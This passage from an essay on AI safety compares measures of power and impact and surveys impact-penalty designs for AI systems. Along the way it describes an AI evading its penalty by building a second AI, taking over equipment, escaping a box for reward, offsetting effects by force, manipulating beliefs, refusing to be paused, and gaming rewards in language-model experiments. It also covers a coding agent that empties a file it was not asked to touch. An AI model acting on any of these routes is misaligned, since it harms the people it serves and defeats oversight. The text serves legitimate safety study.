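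POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − u(s)].

Here u is a goal drawn at random from some distribution, u(s) is its reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the best total discounted reward the agent could expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts u(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front puts the total on the scale of a single step's reward.

Suppose a ship can sail to any of n ports in one step and stay there. If each port's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, POWER is the expected value of the largest reward, which is n/(n + 1).

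An older measure counts options without using goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it in 2005 as a nearly universal alternative to designing a new utility function for each case. An agent's *empowerment* over n steps is

max I(A; S),

where A is the agent's sequence of n actions, S is what its sensors detect afterwards, and I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart.

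| Ports the ship can reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.800 | 2 bits |
| 16 | 0.941 | 4 bits |

POWER and empowerment can rank events differently. Clearing a strait so that a ship can reach two ports instead of one adds 0.167 to its POWER and 1 bit to its empowerment. A treaty that opens 16 ports instead of 4 adds only 0.141 to POWER but 2 bits to empowerment. POWER grows more slowly because the best of four ports is usually already fairly good for a given goal.

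Unreliable control reduces empowerment. If the ship has two ports to choose from but the crew mishears one order in ten, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The options also have to be visible, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv emphasise in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008). A captain who couldn't tell one port from another would have no empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a sensor that picks out the parts of the world an agent seeks to control. Measuring empowerment requires choosing a sensor, which is much like choosing a family of goals.

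Empowerment over a fixed number of steps also misses some kinds of control. Suppose a ship makes two stops, with two possible ports for each. On one route, the first stop determines the second, while on another the captain can choose each separately. The captain has more control on the second route, but empowerment is 1 bit at each stop on both routes. Turner, Smith and colleagues give an example with this structure, and acknowledge that measuring control over the whole path could fix the problem.

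POWER and empowerment can both stay the same when one option replaces another. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The number of reachable states might not change, so empowerment wouldn't register the loss of the sushi. Relative reachability would, because it counts each lost state separately. The canal could also leave the number of options unchanged if it opened one trade route and silted up another, but most merchants in the town would notice the difference.

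POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the greatest possible POWER. Turner, Smith and colleagues therefore look for POWER rankings that hold under most ways of swapping the goals' rewards between states. This raises the dispute about which goals to count again.

Both measures assume that the agent acts as well as possible, which can be unrealistic. Some set of numbers would win next week's lottery, but it seems wrong to say that everyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. Turner, Smith and colleagues suggest using the best behaviour the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random,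 3/4 if it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. Learning a secret can therefore be consequential even if nothing else in the world changes, as when someone learns the code for the 100 units.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) relies more on actual behaviour. It calculates the mutual information using the actions an agent actually takes, averages it over the situations the agent encounters, and calls the result *effective empowerment*. Suppose the only choice is whether to use the code, and using it has a visible result. The holder's ordinary empowerment is 1 bit. If they use the code with probability 0.01, the mutual information between their choice and the result is only 0.08 bits. A measure based on actual behaviour therefore gives the code a low score, as the expectation gap does.

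### The value of control

In decision theory, the value of control is how much better a decision-maker could do by also choosing whether X happens. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define both this and the value of information using *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams show an agent's decision, its utility and other variables as points, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An arrow into the decision means that the agent knows that variable's value before choosing.

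A variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision raises the best attainable utility. It has value of control if letting the agent decide how the variable behaves raises that utility. Both depend on what the agent could achieve if we changed the diagram.

The two values have a simple relation when X is a yes-or-no event. We can reuse the symbols from the formula for the value of information, where V₀ is the best expected utility without knowing whether X happened. Suppose X is the better result, and that choosing X has the same effects as X happening by itself. Then

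value of control = V(X) − V₀.

Subtracting the value of information, p × V(X) + (1 − p) × V(not-X) − V₀, and rearranging gives

value of control = value of information + (1 − p) × [V(X) − V(not-X)].

The term in square brackets is the change in attainable utility for someone who learns whether X happened. Control is therefore worth at least as much as information, and the difference is this change multiplied by the chance that things would otherwise have gone badly.

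For the prize behind one of two doors, the term in brackets is 0, so deciding where the prize goes is worth 50, the same as finding out. Finding out whether the unstoppable asteroid will hit is worth nothing to the goal of survival, but whether it hits changes attainable utility by 100. If the asteroid has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting, control over it is worth 1.

This shows why the value of control can't replace the gap as a measure of significance. Human extinction would be equally bad whether its chance were 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, but the value of controlling the asteroid would be 10,000 times smaller in the second case. The value of control measures how useful it would be to choose the outcome, which depends on how likely a good outcome is anyway.

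A variable can have value of control even if nobody can influence it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The user's original opinions affect the clicks, so choosing them would be valuable, but the algorithm can't change what the user thought before seeing any posts. It can change what the user thinks afterwards, and they call the incentive to do so an *instrumental control incentive*. Such an incentive is possible only if there is a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. To remove it, they suggest rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, so that changing the user's opinions wouldn't increase the reward.

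The same distinction applies to disasters. The asteroid has value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because no causal path leads from anyone's decision to it. Such a path would exist if engineers learned how to deflect it. If they were sure to use the invention, it would be consequential for survival as measured by both attainable utility and the expectation gap. If they probably wouldn't use it, it would still greatly change attainable utility but hardly affect the expectation gap.

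Value of control is also a good test of whether a variable is only a symptom. A sailor would gain nothing by forcing a barometer's needle to "fair", because the needle doesn't affect the weather. But the definition lets the agent change how a variable responds to its causes, so a broken barometer can have value of control, because repairing it would help the sailor decide when to leave port.

### Whose power counts

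Measures of power describe the abilities of a particular agent, so the same event can have very different scores for different agents. If a thief steals the code for the 100 units, attainable utility rises by 100 for the thief, falls by 100 for the owner and doesn't change for a prisoner in a distant country. The expectation gap depends on a forecaster's beliefs, but it doesn't require us to choose whose abilities to measure.

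Naiff and Goel call these measures *indexical* and describe a loophole they create for AI systems. An AI penalized for gaining power could build a second AI and let that one gain power instead, because the penalty covers only the first AI's abilities. The loophole doesn't help against a penalty for losing abilities. It also works only if building the second AI doesn't itself incur a large penalty and the first AI doesn't control the second once it starts to act, since the second AI's actions would otherwise count as the first's own. Naiff and Goel report that these conditions are too easy to meet to make the loophole harmless.

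Another reply is to measure everyone's power instead of one agent's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes AI systems that aim to manage the total power of humans. The paper tests the idea in a gridworld and argues that such systems might be safer than ones that maximise some other reward. For example, it predicts that they would ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes. But it also finds that such a system might manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let anyone pause it, or shift power from some people to others, whenever this raised the total. The paper leaves open whether all these effects are undesirable, and calls for tests in larger settings with real people.

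A total is less suitable for measuring significance, because the thief's gain would cancel the owner's loss. We could ignore the signs and add up the sizes of everyone's changes, which would give the theft a score of 200. But we would still need a common scale for different people's abilities, and we would have to decide whom to include. If we leave out the inhabitants of the distant planet, their deaths still count for nothing.

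Even one person's power depends on what others will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a human who acts alongside a robot. It considers the best way the human could act, which the paper calls "a device for scoring the state" and not a prediction, but it averages over what the robot is likely to do. Similarly, the code gives its holder 100 units only if the bank is certain to honour it. If there is an even chance that the bank will refuse, the holder can expect at most 50. Calculating attainable utility therefore still requires forecasting how everyone else will behave.

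## What happens when an AI system is told to keep the measure low

The AI system that Armstrong and Levinstein want to restrain with a penalty for impact maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is the task goal, R is the importance measure or another of their definitions of impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact counts against success. A historian would only calculate R, but this system searches for plans that make it small. The search may turn up plans that have a low score and are still harmful.

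### Comparing the world with and without the system

X is again the event that a signal gets through and switches the system on. The system estimates R separately for each plan it might follow. The builders want to use the system, so they make not-X very improbable, and this doesn't affect the comparison.

In the slightly different 2012 design from *The mathematics of reduced impact*, one AI writes the source code of a second, and a random event has a small chance of erasing the code as it is output. The design penalizes the first AI according to how much the second would change the world.

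Armstrong and Levinstein also put their system in a sealed box, so that the two kinds of world don't differ merely because a machine is running. This leaves only the system's decisions to be measured. The box isn't meant to restrain the system, since the penalty is supposed to do that.

Repeated attempts to switch the system on would weaken the penalty. If the signal fails and the builders succeed the next day, the worlds "without" the system contain the same system, switched on a day later. A plan to seize the port would then make little difference to anyone's long-term expectations, because the system would seize it either way. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting one of Armstrong's other methods to make the system ignore these attempts.

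### Choosing the weight

Suppose the harbour town asks an AI to clear silt from a shipping channel. The system can choose to do nothing, dredge carefully, or seize every ship and crane on the coast to be sure of finishing. The table gives its expected success for an easy version of the task and a hard one.

| Plan | u, easy task | u, hard task | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dredge carefully | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
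| Seize the equipment | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

For the easy task, the system dredges carefully whenever μ is between 0.2 and 9, so the builders have plenty of room for error in setting it. This is why Armstrong and Levinstein want a task goal with an upper limit that is easy to get close to. For the hard task, no value of μ makes the system dredge carefully, because seizing the equipment brings more success per unit of impact than dredging. The system seizes the equipment if μ is below 1.67 and does nothing if μ is above that.

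In between, the safe range of μ can be very narrow. If careful dredging achieved 0.17 on the hard task, the system would choose it only when μ was between 1.66 and 1.70. If builders lowered μ from 1.75 to 1.65, the system would go straight from doing nothing to seizing the equipment.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a danger in the obvious procedure for setting μ, which is to start with a value so large that the system does nothing and lower it until the system does something useful. Even after a million harmless steps, the next one could skip the safe range entirely.

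They consider it a worse problem that even modest tasks may have no safe range. People might report and discuss that the AI had done anything at all, and this could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI. If the system can predict such effects, every useful action has a large R. In 2012 Armstrong set the problem aside by assumption. He suggested, among other things, committing to a million different experiments with such systems, so that no single run would matter much to society.

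Overman and Bayati have a method for adjusting the weight automatically. Their penalty adds up how far other models' scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe default. After each action, the weight λ changes by

η × (ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and η sets the size of the steps. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stops drifting when about one action in ten is a violation.

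Overman and Bayati tried this on text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which people have labelled the unethical choices. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed violations on 21.5 per cent of its moves. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent, and the agent's average reward fell only from 54 to 49, which is within the noise. But the method can't remove Armstrong and Levinstein's worry, because it learns from violations that have already happened. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

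### Good effects count as impact

The measure counts good and bad changes alike, so a cure for cancer has a large impact. That is correct for a measure of significance, but it is a problem if we want a cure from an AI system told to keep the measure low. Armstrong and Levinstein say that they really want a low *negative* impact, but that nobody can define the negative impacts in advance.

Taking the largest gap makes this worse. Suppose a system plans to raise one patient's chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.9, and that patient's survival is a goal in the family. The plan has an R of at least 0.8. Curing a million such patients would have the same R, and so would lowering a healthy person's chance from 0.9 to 0.1. Once the system has decided to cure one patient, it can reduce anyone else's chance of survival by as much as 0.8 without increasing the penalty. Adding up the gaps would prevent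 this, but the penalty for curing a thousand patients would then be a thousand times the penalty for curing one.

There is a further conflict if people want the task done, since Armstrong and Levinstein hope that the family will cover everything people care about. Suppose the task goal u is itself in the family, all the goals run from 0 to 1, and the task has no chance of success without the system. R is then at least as large as the expected value of u, so

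U ≤ (1 − μ) × E(u|X).

No value of the weight μ makes a careful plan the best one. If μ is above 1, no plan scores higher than doing nothing. If μ is below 1, a careful plan that achieves 0.9 and affects nothing else scores 0.9 × (1 − μ), but a complete takeover that achieves 1 and has the maximum R of 1 scores 1 − μ, which is higher.

The takeover wins because a scale from 0 to 1 limits the penalty it can receive. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by placing no upper limit on R. If the takeover caused a gap of 50 for some goal, the careful plan would be best for any μ between about 0.002 and 1. A scale from 0 to 1 is convenient for comparing historical events but can be dangerous in a penalty. Removing u from the family would also help, but probably not much, because a merchant who profits from a clear channel has nearly the same goal.

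### Offsetting effects and holding the world still

In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky made a more basic objection to the proposal to compare worlds by long lists of variables. An AI with a large penalty for differences has a reason to gain enough power to cancel them. He imagined it using massive amounts of nanotechnology to force the world back onto the path it would have taken if the AI had never existed. In his example, a sneeze prevents a hurricane in Florida, so the AI destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

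Christiano replied that the AI can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, the AI will never accept a penalty above 1, because no success at the task could make up for it. The objection would therefore fail if massive nanotechnology reliably carried a penalty of at least 1 and some useful plan increased u by more than its penalty.

This seems right as long as doing nothing keeps the measure low. It doesn't in the commenter's example, where the AI could foresee that its answer would lead to a new source of energy. People have already asked the question, and a refusal would show them how important the answer is. Suppose answering scores 6 on the measure, refusing scores 7, and answering and then forcibly suppressing the consequences scores 3. Every option now scores above 1, and the forcible one scores lowest. Christiano's argument needs a baseline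 that the system can still return to.

The importance measure partly avoids Yudkowsky's scenario. It compares expectations, so unpredictable changes in the weather barely affect it, as Christiano argued about the sneeze. Separate goals also make crude offsetting less useful. If the total number of deaths were the only goal, a system that cured a thousand patients could cancel the effect by killing a thousand other people. But killing others doesn't cancel the effect of the cures when each patient's survival is a separate goal.

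But the system could still cancel the benefit itself. If its task is to discover a cure, it gets full credit once the cure exists, and it can keep R low by preventing patients from ever receiving it. A wider family of goals strengthens this incentive, because use of the cure would affect more of those goals.

Christiano doubted that Armstrong's approach could produce a generally useful system. He defended a much narrower case, in which the AI works in an insulated box for half an hour and writes its answer in one register. The operators then destroy everything in the box except the register, and read the answer after an hour. The penalty covers only what happens outside the box during that hour.

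Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure added any safety here, or whether it all came from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer. Christiano answered that an AI asked to maximise a reward signal might break out of the box to obtain it, and the penalty discourages this. He described the penalty as "just a formalization of 'stay in the box'", and agreed that the answer in the register could still be harmful.

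### Exempting the intended output

It is easier to say what good we want from an AI than to list every harm we don't want, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the intended output from the penalty. Suppose the system will send a message, O. The builders add a device that sends a random message if the system stays off, so that O is possible in both cases. They then compare the world in which the system sent O with the world in which the device happened to send O. For the importance measure, this amounts to including O in every set of background facts.

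If O is good advice about where to dig a canal, the canal's benefits no longer count against the system, since the town would dig it in both worlds. Anything the system does besides sending O still counts.

The drawback is that nothing now restrains the content of O. The system incurs no penalty for its message, whether it leads readers to a cure or into disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that this output can still be very dangerous. Their method blocks the other routes by which the system could influence the world and leaves all the risk in the message.

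A variation exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose the system recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if it is switched off. A year later, if the chosen stock has outperformed all the others, the system's owners announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. The system might therefore raise the chance of the announcement from one in a thousand to one in two without being penalized for the increase. But to keep the penalty low, the world in which its advice succeeds has to look like one in which the random pick was lucky.

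This only works if luck could plausibly have produced the result, which limits what the system can be used for. A random choice among a thousand stocks will sometimes be the best one, but random text will almost never describe a cure for cancer. A world where it did would be so strange that we could take little reassurance from our world resembling it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's most elaborate proposal uses two systems, Alice and Bob, which each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each system evaluates its actions only for worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so supplying the first has a low impact. In fact both systems are on, and together they deflect the asteroid. This works only if neither learns about the other. Two robots that could see each other would have to act on an assumption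 contradicted by what they observed, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

### Many systems, and a penalty based on the system's own beliefs

Many individually harmless contributions can add up to a disaster, just as two can add up to a rescue. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem and suggest making each system indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, though how well this works depends on the case.

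Suppose two systems run a port together, and each would do the whole job if the other failed. Switching off either one changes nothing, so each has an R of about zero even if together they transform the town. Telling each system to assume the other is off solves this, because each then counts the whole transformation as its own effect.

Suppose a hundred systems each take 1 per cent of the fish in a bay, and the fishery collapses if the total is above 50 per cent. Assuming that the other systems are off doesn't help, because one system alone would do almost no damage, and nor does assuming that they are on, because the fishery would then collapse even without that one system. The penalty works only if X is the event that all hundred are on, which requires someone to know about all of them and treat them as one system. Armstrong and Levinstein call their suggestion a patch. They would prefer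 a proof that no further problems remain, since people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may be before the design is safe.

They also worry that the system calculates R from its own probabilities. Unlike an ordinary utility function, which scores the world, R scores what the system believes about the world, so changing those beliefs can lower the penalty without making anyone safer. The harbourmaster who blamed plague on bad air expected the town to be equally healthy with or without the infected ship. A system could similarly keep R low by not finding out what its plans would do.

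The problem becomes more serious if the system can modify itself. Armstrong and Levinstein are not fully reassured by the hope that a system committed to low impact would make sure any later version of it was too. If the builders define the probabilities as whatever a certain piece of hardware produces, changing the hardware changes the penalty. A sloppy definition of how the system processes its inputs might leave a similar loophole. They add that an agent whose goal is not a utility function will tend to replace that goal if it can, and R is not a utility function.

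### Why a good description can be a bad target

Suppose the measure gives a misleadingly low score to one harmful plan in 10,000. A historian who uses it to rank a hundred events will probably never notice. A system that searches through a million harmful plans will find about a hundred with misleading scores, and it will choose one of them if that plan does the task best. The system selects for the measure's errors, even though the measure is as accurate as it was for the historian.

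Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show how this happens with simpler scores. They had language models play text versions of small grid games in which the visible reward differs from a hidden score for doing what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a race track and earns reward for crossing arrows on it. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly. In a game about watering tomatoes, the model's visible reward was 13.3 and its hidden score was 3.4.

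They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Training raised that reward but not the hidden score. The models were capable enough at the start to fall into a behavior that earned high reward before they had found a safer one. None of these rewards was an impact penalty, and the models are much weaker than today's best, so the results don't show how a system would treat R. But they are a good reason not to assume that a score stays accurate after a model is trained on it.

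A high hidden score could also be misleading. One model scored very high in a game that tests whether agents avoid being interrupted, but only because it misidentified the interruption square as an object to collect and walked into it.

### Recent penalties for language-model agents

The nearest recent relative of the importance measure is a penalty proposed by Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. *Corrigible* agents let people correct them or shut them down. For a single decision, the penalty is

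(1/k) × Σ |E(uᵢ|before) − E(uᵢ|after)|,

where the k goals uᵢ all run from 0 to 1 and the expectations use the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. Nayebi presents this as an extension of attainable utility preservation, but in the single-decision case it uses ordinary expected utilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do. It takes the average gap instead of the largest, so the canal's four goals would give 0.258 instead of 0.4, and it doesn't vary the background facts.

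Nayebi also treats the weight differently, giving the agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for failures on higher-priority objectives. This replaces the search for a safe μ with a fixed ranking. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game then meets the conditions for corrigibility that apply to such a game. The theorem is about an idealised agent and still relies on a good choice of goals.

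Work on real language-model agents mostly uses specific rules. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train agents by rewarding them for finishing the task and penalizing particular actions that a program can detect, such as deleting a database. On a set of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for one trained only on success. Both completed about a tenth of the tasks. When Li and Shi used only the penalty, the agents learned to do nothing and success fell to zero in every run, as Armstrong and Levinstein expected would happen with a very large μ.

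*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that penalties for side effects come from reinforcement learning, and that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing finished models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built 150 such tests for coding agents, called *VeriHarm-Bench*. Each test has one program that checks whether the agent completed the task and another that checks whether it caused a particular harm. In one test, the user wants a script that merges two files and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. One agent achieved this by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. Leading agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm. The 37 per cent figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because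 Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which earlier models had caused harm.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects as changes the agent wasn't permitted to make. Its 201 office tasks specify which emails, calendar entries and support tickets an agent may change, and any other change counts as a violation. Eleven models committed violations in 15.2 per cent of runs. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8 per cent overall and 4.1 per cent for tasks with unambiguous instructions. Whether a change is a violation doesn't depend on how high it scores on the importance measure. An unwanted ticket comment is a violation even if it affects nobody's goals, and an email that ruins the company is permitted if the user asked for it.

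None of these projects trains or tests an agent with the importance measure itself. A likely reason is that R is hard to compute. A program can quickly check whether an agent has deleted a file, but to compute R it would have to forecast how well a large family of goals would be achieved if nobody had switched the agent on.
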